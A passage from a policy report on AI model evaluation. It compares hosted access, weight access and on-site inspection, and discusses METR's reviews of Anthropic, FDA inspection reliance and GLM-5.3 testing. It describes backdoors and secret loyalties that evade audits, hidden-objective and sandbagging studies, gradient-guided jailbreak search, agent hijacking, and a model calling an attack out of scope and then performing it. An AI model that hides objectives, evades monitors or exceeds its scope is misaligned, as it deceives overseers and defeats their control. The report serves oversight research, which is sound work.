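Evaluators can also check a developer's records for inconsistencies. If a developer lists its training runs, evaluators can add up the computing power those runs needed and compare the total with the developer's computing bills. A large difference might mean the list is incomplete, though failed runs and research experiments also use computing power.

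A record that is missing altogether is harder to notice at an AI developer than at a drug plant. Drug rules specify which records a plant must keep for each batch, so an FDA reviewer knows what to expect. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without an agreed list of what a developer should document, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a file is complete.

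### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Their only source for the review was Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they relied on what Anthropic told them, although METR had also tested earlier Claude models itself.

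Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. But a veto matters even if a developer rarely uses it, because readers see only the reviews the developer allows. This review was critical enough to suggest that Anthropic wasn't allowing only favorable reviews.

#### What the argument depends on

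The misalignment section of the report contains eight main claims, several of them with supporting claims. Testers who can only send inputs to the model can check few of them properly:

| Claim by Anthropic, shortened | Evidence that would test it | Available through hosted access? |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities | Tests, including further training | Partly |
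| Anthropic's training methods probably didn't produce hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour | Training records | No |
| Its alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely | Tests of behaviour, and the model's internal signals | Partly |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from most reversible threats that arise inside the company | Logs and trials of the monitoring system | No |
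| The risk that someone deliberately built in misalignment is low | Security records and interviews | No |

Some of these claims reinforce each other. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment of this kind is very unlikely, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones. If one reason is weak, the others may still be enough. But the reasons aren't fully independent, because a model's ability to recognise tests, for example, could make both earlier and current models look better aligned than they are.

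The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude can point out flaws in the reasoning, but its review is not an independent check because the models being assessed are Claude models.

#### Where METR agreed and disagreed

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' abilities still being limited, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training being strong. Of these, outsiders can test abilities most directly, although they may underestimate them.

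A conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with each more capable model. If METR had agreed because the monitoring was excellent, its agreement might also have applied to the next model. Because METR relied on the models' limited ability instead, a government that read the review in October could use it as evidence about the July models, but it would be much weaker evidence about later ones.

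The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That is a serious objection, because a report of low risk is informative only if the same methods would have produced a different report on a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the methods always report low risk when it is low. A reassuring report lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the methods detect a high risk 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 7 per cent if they detect it 30 per cent of the time.

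The internal report also included examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. A developer could withhold such examples without wishing to hide bad news, because an example of how a model got past a monitor is useful to an attacker as well as embarrassing to the developer.

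#### Reviews with more or less evidence

METR's other reviews of Anthropic drew on different evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) distinguishes internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. The distinction is useful because answers written for a reviewer are easier to tailor than documents that engineers wrote months earlier for their own use. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. METR agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk partly because the model was already in public use.

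A reviewer can sometimes find a gap in an argument without seeing much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research. That conclusion doesn't imply that the risk was high.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR much wider access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the new arrangement gives Anthropic no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

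METR used such access to review the August report's section on automated research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Giving a reviewer wider access doesn't necessarily give readers more evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that reads the assessment gets the judgement of a better-informed reviewer, but it can't check most of the evidence that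 reviewer saw.

Such disclosures at least show readers how much they are taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore rely more on the published evidence in that report than on that in the November assessment.

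### When the FDA accepts another regulator's inspection

A government can also rely on another government's findings instead of the company's. Since 2012, American law has allowed the FDA to recognise a foreign regulator's inspections, but only after the FDA determines that the regulator can meet American requirements.

The FDA has such agreements, known as mutual recognition agreements, with European regulators. GAO reports that European regulators' inspections of plants in their own countries replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. Over the same period, the FDA's own foreign inspections fell from 977 to 621. The European share of the combined total rose from about 9 per cent to almost a quarter.

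The FDA can use another regulator's report in place of its own visit only if that regulator has inspected the plant. It used European reports on plants outside Europe about 30 times in fiscal year 2021 but fewer than five times in 2023, because European inspectors were making fewer trips to those plants.

Where the FDA has no mutual recognition agreement, it assesses each foreign inspection report individually, which takes a lot of work. One three-page report had too little detail for the FDA to use. A short report may be accurate, but a reader who doesn't know which rooms and records the inspectors examined can't tell what a clean result covers.

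India and China have more of the foreign plants that make drugs for the American market than any other countries, nearly 40 per cent between them, but the FDA has no mutual recognition agreement with either. FDA officials told GAO that the obstacles were both countries' capacity to oversee their own plants and the maturity of their regulatory systems. The agency also lacked the resources to start the process with any new partner. It therefore has to collect its own evidence in both countries.

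Even with an agreement, the FDA sometimes sends its own investigators when a confidential informant has raised a concern, when a case is likely to go to court, or when the European inspection had a different scope. The scope can differ because, for example, sunscreen with a protection factor is a drug in the United States but a cosmetic in Europe.

Other regulators rely more on each other's inspections. Five of the seven that GAO consulted use shared inspection results for most of their decisions about foreign plants. Japan's regulator also uses them, but never bases a decision on them alone.

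### Cooperation between AI institutes

The British and American AI institutes have mostly tested models together rather than accepting each other's results. In 2024, they ran separate but complementary tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Kimi K3, they published one joint assessment. As with the hybrid drug inspections, a joint text can hide what each side would have concluded by itself.

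A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first meeting in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. In the network's first joint exercise, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two governments can therefore report different scores for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

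Cooperation on closed models also depends on politics. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the United States had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated purpose was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

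The administration soon changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the British institute early access, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The British institute could test second and still produce results as good and as independent as before, if it had enough time with the model before release. But a delay could leave it with no time to test, and the British government would then have to rely on whatever the Americans chose to share. The developer might also change the model after the American review, in which case the two governments would test different versions.

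### Conditions for relying on another government's result

#### The same model

Evaluators can rely on another government's report only if that government tested the model they care about, just as American regulators can rely on a European inspection only if the inspector saw the production line that serves the American market. Different models can share a product name, so the evaluators need better evidence that the model was the same, which signed hashes from the servers could provide. The two governments also need to compare the safeguards, instructions and tools used with the model.

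#### The same scope

A result covers only the question the testers asked. If the British institute finds that a model can't complete a simulated network attack, the American centre can't use this as evidence about biological weapons. The mismatch can be less obvious when both governments use the same term, because "cyber capability" might mean finding flaws in one evaluation and exploiting them in another.

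#### A known method

A partner has to know what the testers did, including their tools, budgets and number of attempts. The three-page drug report failed this condition, and a bare announcement that American agencies had decided a model fell below the threshold for a "covered frontier model" would fail it too. The White House could share its unpublished framework confidentially with Britain, but outsiders would still have to trust both governments.

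#### Independent access

Two governments that test through the same developer's service can make the same mistake. Suppose each evaluation misses a dangerous ability with probability *m*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If two evaluators each miss half of the dangerous abilities and their errors are independent, both will miss 25 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same hidden filter affects both, both will miss 45 per cent, so the second evaluation lowers the share missed only from 50 to 45 per cent. Using different tasks and prompts would lower the correlation, but giving one evaluator access to the model's weights would lower it more, because the developer's server could no longer affect both sets of results.

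#### How strict the conditions need to be

A government needs less trust to accept another government's claim that a model can do something than a claim that it can't. If the British institute sends the American centre an attack that it says a model wrote, the centre can check that the attack works by running it against its own test computer. It still needs evidence that the model wrote the attack without human help.

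The centre has no such shortcut when the British institute reports that a model failed every task. It can check the transcripts and repeat some of the tests, but it may miss the same abilities the British testers did unless it puts in more effort or tries other methods.

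## What only the weights can settle

When a model fails every task evaluators send through its developer's interface, sending more tasks may only produce more failures. Evaluators with the weights can also train the model further, read its internal state while it works, and rerun the same test on the same copy a year later. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case that rigorous audits need this kind of access. Researchers have since measured some of the benefits, and the evidence supports some parts of the case more strongly than others.

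### The argument for access to the weights

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors can examine a model much more thoroughly with access to its internals than with outputs alone, and that readers need to know what access the auditors had to interpret an audit properly. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from wider access. The paper's conclusions depend on several premises that later results support to different degrees.

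#### Queries reach too few inputs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are unreliable for finding backdoors because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports this premise. The researchers trained models to secretly serve one party's interests under a narrow condition, then tried five black-box techniques on each model. None detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated it. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so its true detection rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Detection improved modestly when the auditors also knew whom the model served, but a real evaluator usually wouldn't know this. The result shows that audits limited to queries can fail badly, but not that auditors with the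 weights would have succeeded.

#### Queries can't separate a model from its filters

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with black-box access can't study a model separately from the filters around it. This is true of an ordinary customer account, but a cooperative developer can switch the filters off, as American developers did for CAISI. The evaluators then have to trust that the filters are off.

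#### Outputs can mislead

Developers who know the test questions can correct a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also warn that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. In the British institute's replays of the July incident, Claude Mythos 5 often said that an attack was out of scope and then carried it out, which supports the warning. But the institute found this mismatch without the weights, so it is more a reason to distrust what models say in interviews than to require access to their internals.

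#### Gradients make attacks stronger

Suppose a tester is looking for 20 meaningless word pieces that make a model comply when she adds them to a forbidden request. If the vocabulary has 50,000 pieces, she can change one of the 20 in about a million ways. Through an interface, she would have to try those changes one at a time. With the weights, she can calculate how sensitive the model's answer is to each position in the input, which gives a rough estimate of how much each of the million changes would help. She then tries a few hundred of the most promising, keeps the best and repeats.

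Testers with hosted access can reuse attacks built this way on an open model. Casper and colleagues note that such attacks were among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2. But if a reused attack fails, an attack designed for the target model might still succeed.

With the weights, testers can also search for misbehavior by changing the model's internal state directly instead of its input. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's internal state when it reads input *x*. The testers look for a small change *d* that makes the model misbehave when its state is *h*(*x*) + *d*. If they could show that no change below a certain size does this, they would have ruled out misbehavior on every input that puts the model in a state within that distance of *h*(*x*), including inputs nobody has thought of. The method can raise false alarms, because there may be no real input that produces the state in which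 the model misbehaved.

Such tests can be useful even for a model that customers reach only through a service. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares attacks that change a model's weights or internal state with attacks that use only prompts. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks the researchers had held back. An evaluator who has tampered with a model can therefore partly predict how well it will resist new prompt attacks.

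#### Internals can show what a model lacks

Casper and colleagues illustrate this premise with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but she may not ask the questions on which those answers differ. With access to the model's internal state, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information.

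The word "probably" is needed because the information could be there in a form that the classifier can't detect, just as a model may have an ability that testers fail to bring out. The result would also be ambiguous if the classifier succeeded, since a model can represent a user's politics without those politics affecting its answers.

The information auditors want may also be absent from the model's internal state when they look. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested methods of extracting secrets from models trained to keep them. Reading the internals consistently worked better than using inputs and outputs alone, but other techniques worked even better. When asked directly, a model could refuse without retrieving the secret, so its internal state often contained no trace of it. Auditors who read internals therefore still need to find questions that make the model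 retrieve the information.

#### Further training uncovers dormant abilities

This premise has the strongest support. Casper and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse may leave the harmful ability in place, and further training on a few examples can bring it back. The experiments with password-locked models and the British sandbagging exercise both showed that training on correct examples could recover abilities that prompting had missed.

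Developers can often improve a model through training by much more than evaluators usually attempt. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, on ExploitBench, where they averaged 3.37 and 8.34 out of 16. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level of attack on eight tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. An evaluator with GLM-5.2's weights and a small training budget would not have measured all of that gain, but could have checked whether training was starting to raise the score.

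Researchers are also standardising tests of how well safeguards survive further training. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many attacks and defences in one toolkit. After each attack, it measures both the model's general ability and whether it complies with harmful requests, because an attack that removes every refusal but ruins the model is of little use to a criminal. It also covers training done for harmless purposes, which can weaken safeguards by accident.

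### The search for a hidden objective

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of different kinds of access is a 2025 Anthropic exercise, described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, a program that grades replies during training. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models have odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes, and it catered to them while hiding why.

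Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used internal features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is weaker evidence for the value of weights than it looks. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team that could only query the model would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The three successful teams also had the training data, which included the documents about reward models. A team with the data but not the weights might have succeeded, and nobody tested a team with the weights but not the data.

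#### Automated auditors

Researchers can run many more audits if an AI model does the investigating. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a Llama model in four ways. One model flatters users, for example, and another is secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

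| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Access to internals? | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Editing the internal state to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
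| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |

The three best methods take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. A model that has learned not to reveal a secret in that role may reveal it when it writes the user's side of the conversation. The helper model matters because it generates many varied prompts, and without it these methods did no better than chat.

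Sheshadri and colleagues class these methods as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs. A commercial chat service may still block them by adding its own formatting to every request. Government evaluators could ask developers for an interface that accepts raw text and lets the evaluator write the start of the model's reply. This would expose none of the weights, so developers would have little reason to refuse for fear of theft.

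The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. When they used documents that described the behaviour, plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6 or 82.6 per cent of investigations, depending on how the model had been trained not to confess. When they used conversations that demonstrated it, the technique succeeded in about 31 per cent on average. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, but a real model with a bad objective may have had no such descriptions in its training data.

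Access to internals produced a smaller gain. Among models trained on documents and less strongly trained not to confess, it raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, averaged over five tools. Among models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. These figures may understate how much the internals can reveal, because the investigator sometimes neglected its tools or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Human experts might use the same tools better, but in the sandbagging exercise they tried several promising internal methods only after learning the answers, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

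Together, these results give evaluators a much stronger reason to seek access to fine-tune a model than to inspect its internals. Inspection can provide leads, but with current tools it rarely settles a question by itself.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

#### What CAISI gained from a fixed copy

For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai's service. It warned that tests through such services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to provide that version to its own users. It checked its setup for mistakes by reproducing Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks.

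When a score changes, evaluators with a fixed copy of the model can rule out a change in the model itself. For example, when Z.ai's recommended prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, CAISI could attribute the increase to the prompt because nothing else needed to change. A tester with hosted access who saw the same increase from one day to the next would also have to consider whether the developer had updated the model overnight.

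Other institutes can also test the same weights. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points in CAISI's July assessment and 21.0 per cent in Japan's. For the closed model Claude Opus 4.8, the two figures were 38.1 and 32.6 per cent. CAISI had tested Opus 4.8 with its system-level safeguards off, which might explain the larger gap, but without a copy of the weights, neither institute could rule out a difference in the model itself. The close agreement on GLM-5.2 may be partly luck, because the comparison covers only two models and CAISI later scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent.

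#### Safeguards on a downloaded model

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer 30 malicious hacking questions. The model refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only misuse through prompts. The results are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

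The caveat applies less to CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that a user's AI agent reads. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This result remains useful for a downloaded model, because the person running the agent would be the victim and has no reason to remove its defences. But she could weaken them accidentally by training the model for her own work, so she should repeat the test afterwards.

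#### GLM-5.3 before and after its release

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, it offered selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

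CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by the time it published its assessment on 17 September. Anthropic's followed on 29 September and Japan's on 30 October. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the simple techniques that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work against Claude models with safeguards on.

The Japanese institute nearly published a badly wrong score. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The evaluators read the transcripts and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how their software handled the model's reasoning, and its average rose to 8.34. The same changes raised GLM-5.2's average only to 3.37. Because the evaluators changed all three settings at once, they couldn't tell how much each one had contributed.

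An evaluator could have found and fixed this error through hosted access, because the evidence was in the transcripts. The institute may even have used a commercial service. It estimated the usage fee for all 41 tasks at $679.28, which it could have calculated from a service's price list. Fixed weights matter more for explaining why the score improved. If the institute used a service that was free to change the model between the two runs, it couldn't be sure that the new settings alone had raised the score.

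CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was higher, at about 9.8 out of 16. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute usually made only one. A model that succeeds at a task half the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time, so this difference in method could easily explain the gap.

Evaluators could have established many of the conclusions about GLM-5.3 before its weights came out:

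| Conclusion about GLM-5.3 | Access needed to establish it |
|---|---|
| It can build working attacks on some known flaws | Hosted access |
| It scores higher than GLM-5.2 on the same tasks | Hosted access, though fixed copies make the comparison more reliable |
| Prompts can defeat the safeguards on Z.ai's service | Hosted access |
| It remains capable after someone removes its refusals | The weights, or an interface that lets evaluators edit or retrain it |
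| Further training would make it better at hacking | The weights, or an interface that allows training |
| The downloaded model is the one Z.ai served in August | The weights and saved replies from the service |
| It solved the tasks without having seen the answers in training | The training data, or new tasks |

AsiaOne reported that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks in tests by the firm Irregular, and this finding also required only hosted access.

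Conclusions about edited or retrained copies mattered most between 14 August and the release of the weights, when Z.ai could still have changed its plans. But outside evaluators without the weights or a training interface could not test those conclusions during that period. Once the weights were public, anyone could run the tests, but it was too late to keep the model from attackers. An evaluator who wants to advise on whether to release a model's weights therefore needs to retrain the model before release.

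### What evaluators can't learn from the weights

The Japanese institute cautioned that GLM-5.3's training data might have included fixes or attack code for the flaws used in the test. The weights contain whatever the model learned from such material, but evaluators can't reliably recover a list of training documents from them. The weights also don't show how the developer uses the model or which other models the developer has.

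Evaluators can also miss something that is present in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even an evaluator with a complete description of a model can miss a backdoor in it.

The simpler kind uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. The person who plants the backdoor adds a signature check to the model. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a valid signature, in which case it does what the planter wants. A tester with only queries would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, which is practically impossible if the signature scheme is secure. This method works for any model. A tester with the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because she may notice the part of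 the model that checks signatures.

In the stronger construction, the planter trains the model by the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even with access to the weights and the training data.

The proof for this stronger kind of backdoor covers certain simple types of network, not the large language models that governments test, and it isn't evidence that any developer has planted one. But it does mean that nobody can promise in general that evaluators with the weights and enough time could find every backdoor. To exclude this kind, evaluators would need assurance about the random numbers used in training, which the finished weights don't provide.

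Ordinary hidden behaviours may also escape notice because current tools explain only parts of a large model. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, yet two well-known methods of reading internal states provided little benefit on any type of target. An evaluator who inspects a model and finds nothing suspicious should therefore report which tools she used and how often they detect planted behaviours in similar models, since saying only that she examined the weights tells readers little.

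### The case for hosted access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and argues that it carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. Auditors can use the same tests on models with different internals, and they learn about the actual system rather than a description of it. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, since a service can change and a model can recognise a test. Still, evaluators who have only the weights can't see the filters and instructions that customers encounter, so they also need to test the service.

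#### Theft and cost

Every extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each place holding a copy has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year. If a developer gives copies to five governments, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1 to almost 6 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶), assuming the risks are independent. A government that demands the weights of a dangerous model could therefore cause the misuse it wants to prevent. This is a particular concern for closed models, which have consistently been the most capable in AISI's hacking tests.

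Casper and colleagues reply that auditors needn't be a greater risk than a developer's own employees, who also know its secrets and often move to competitors. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules can reduce the risk from both. This answers worries about trade secrets well, but it is a weaker answer to worries about foreign spies, because they could break into a government's computers without help from its auditors.

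Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip, one of the types CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so evaluators would need at least eight chips just to load the model. They would also need engineers who can configure it correctly. With hosted access, the developer supplies the hardware and the engineers, and the evaluators can spend their money on tests.

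#### Interfaces that expose the internals

The fullest form of structured access is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. Their comparison of the different kinds of access can be simplified as follows:

| Technique | Outputs only | Outputs and word probabilities | De facto white-box interface | Copy of the weights |
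|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and handwritten attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by word probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reading and editing internal states | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Further training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

Commercial services already offer part of this. OpenAI, for instance, let customers train GPT-3.5 on their own examples without giving them the weights. But these services may reject harmful examples, which an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities may need. She would need an account without that filter, and the developer would have to prevent other customers from using her retrained copy.

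Such an interface has to limit what it returns, because outputs can reveal weights. In the toy model that prices flats, the price is 3,000 times the floor area plus 10,000 times the number of rooms. An outsider who doesn't know those two weights can copy the whole model by asking for two prices. Suppose she learns that a two-room flat of 50 square metres costs 170,000 and one of 60 square metres costs 200,000. The extra 10 square metres add 30,000, so the weight for area must be 3,000. Area therefore accounts for 150,000 of the first price, and the remaining 20,000 for two rooms gives a weight of 10,000.

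Large models are far harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues warn that some internal results, such as the products of weights and activations, might make it possible. They add that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk. They therefore propose a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to an auditor's request. Another option is to give auditors a mock version of the model on which they can develop tests without restriction. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model and returns the results.

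All these arrangements leave the developer in control of the computer. If an evaluator asks for 1,000 steps of training and the developer's software carries out only 100, she may conclude that training doesn't help. She can check by also training the model on a harmless skill it lacks, such as using a made-up code. If the model doesn't learn the code, something is wrong with the training. Hardware attestation could provide further evidence that the right software ran on the right weights, though few evaluators can count on it yet.

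#### When a copy is worth the risk

For most closed models, governments should ask for an unfiltered training interface before they ask for the weights. Further training has the best record of revealing abilities that prompts miss, and evaluators can do it without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Governments have a stronger reason to hold the weights when they suspect that the developer might interfere with the tests, or when they need to repeat a result after the developer has withdrawn the model.

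The risk of theft is a much weaker objection when the developer is about to publish the weights. If Z.ai had given evaluators a copy of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a thief would have had the model at most about two weeks before its release. The evaluators could have spent those two weeks removing the model's refusals and training it to attack, while Z.ai could still decide not to release it.

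## What only presence at the developer can settle

An evaluator can't tell from a copy of a model's weights whether someone has stolen them. To find out, she would have to examine the developer's security. She also can't check other claims about the company from the model alone, because neither the weights nor the model's answers record what its staff do. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a US government report, says that evaluators may need to know how a developer makes decisions about testing and release, and what controls it has.

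### Claims about the company

To check such claims, evaluators need roughly the same access to staff, systems and records as an employee, though they don't always have to be on site.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | What evaluators could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained the model | Training code, data and logs, copies of the model saved along the way, and interviews with the engineers | Training that nobody logged |
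| Which versions exist | Stored model files, compared with records of every large computing job | Versions on computers rented elsewhere |
| How staff use models internally | Usage logs, the permissions each AI agent has, and interviews | Use through tools that keep no logs |
| How well the developer guards the weights | Access lists, a trial break-in and an inspection of the data centre | A past theft that left no trace |
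| Whether staff follow stated procedures | A random sample of decisions, with the original dated messages | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

Records from a developer's scheduler, the program that assigns work to its chips, are harder to fake than a list of models that staff write for a visitor. The scheduler records jobs automatically, and engineers rely on it for their own work. If someone deleted a large training run from its records, thousands of chips would seem to have stood idle for weeks.

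#### Training

Suppose a developer says it never penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. If that is false, the model may have learned to leave such plans out, and evaluators who read its reasoning would be falsely reassured. They can't settle this by reading more of the reasoning, because it could contain no such plans whether or not the developer's claim is true. They need the code that scored the model during training and the logs of what it penalised.

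Evaluators could also check a training log by repeating parts of it on the developer's computers:

1. They pick a saved copy of the model at random.
2. They repeat the next stretch of training with the data and settings in the log.
3. They compare the result with the next saved copy.

Small differences are normal because chips don't always round numbers the same way. A large difference means the log is wrong or incomplete. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false and every false one produced a visible mismatch, checking 50 at random would catch at least one about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). For a log with 1,000 stretches, this check would take 5 per cent of the original computing power, which is a lot for a frontier model. The check also can't detect unlogged extra training on another copy. No government evaluator appears to have published such a check.

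#### Internal use, security and procedures

During a period of deep access to OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman found that the company was not monitoring some of its training runs (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Monitoring a training run doesn't change the weights it produces, so no test of the finished model could have shown this.

If evaluators can remove a harmless file from the storage that holds a developer's weights, they have proved that the developer guards the weights badly. If they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed. Even on site, evaluators can't prove that nobody has ever stolen the weights, though they can prove a theft if a copy turns up elsewhere.

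Suppose a developer's policy requires a safety officer to approve every release. A signed form is weak evidence of approval if someone could have filled it in after the release. The original messages would show whether the approval came first, and an interview with the officer might show whether they could have refused.

### What a refusal means

A company may refuse to provide any of this. The refusal is evidence of a problem only if companies with a problem refuse more often than others do. Let *p* be the share of companies with a serious problem, *r*₁ the chance that such a company refuses, and *r*₀ the chance that any other company does. Then:

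P(problem | refusal) = *pr*₁ / [*pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*r*₀]

Evaluators learn more from a refusal when the law punishes it, as an example with invented refusal rates shows. Suppose *p*, the chance that a company has a problem, is 13 per cent. If a company that refuses loses its market, perhaps 20 per cent of companies with a problem would still refuse, but only 1 per cent of the others. A refusal then raises the chance of a problem to about 75 per cent. If refusing carries no penalty and every company has trade secrets to protect, the two rates might be 60 and 40 per cent, and a refusal raises the chance only to about 18 per cent.

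#### Drug plants

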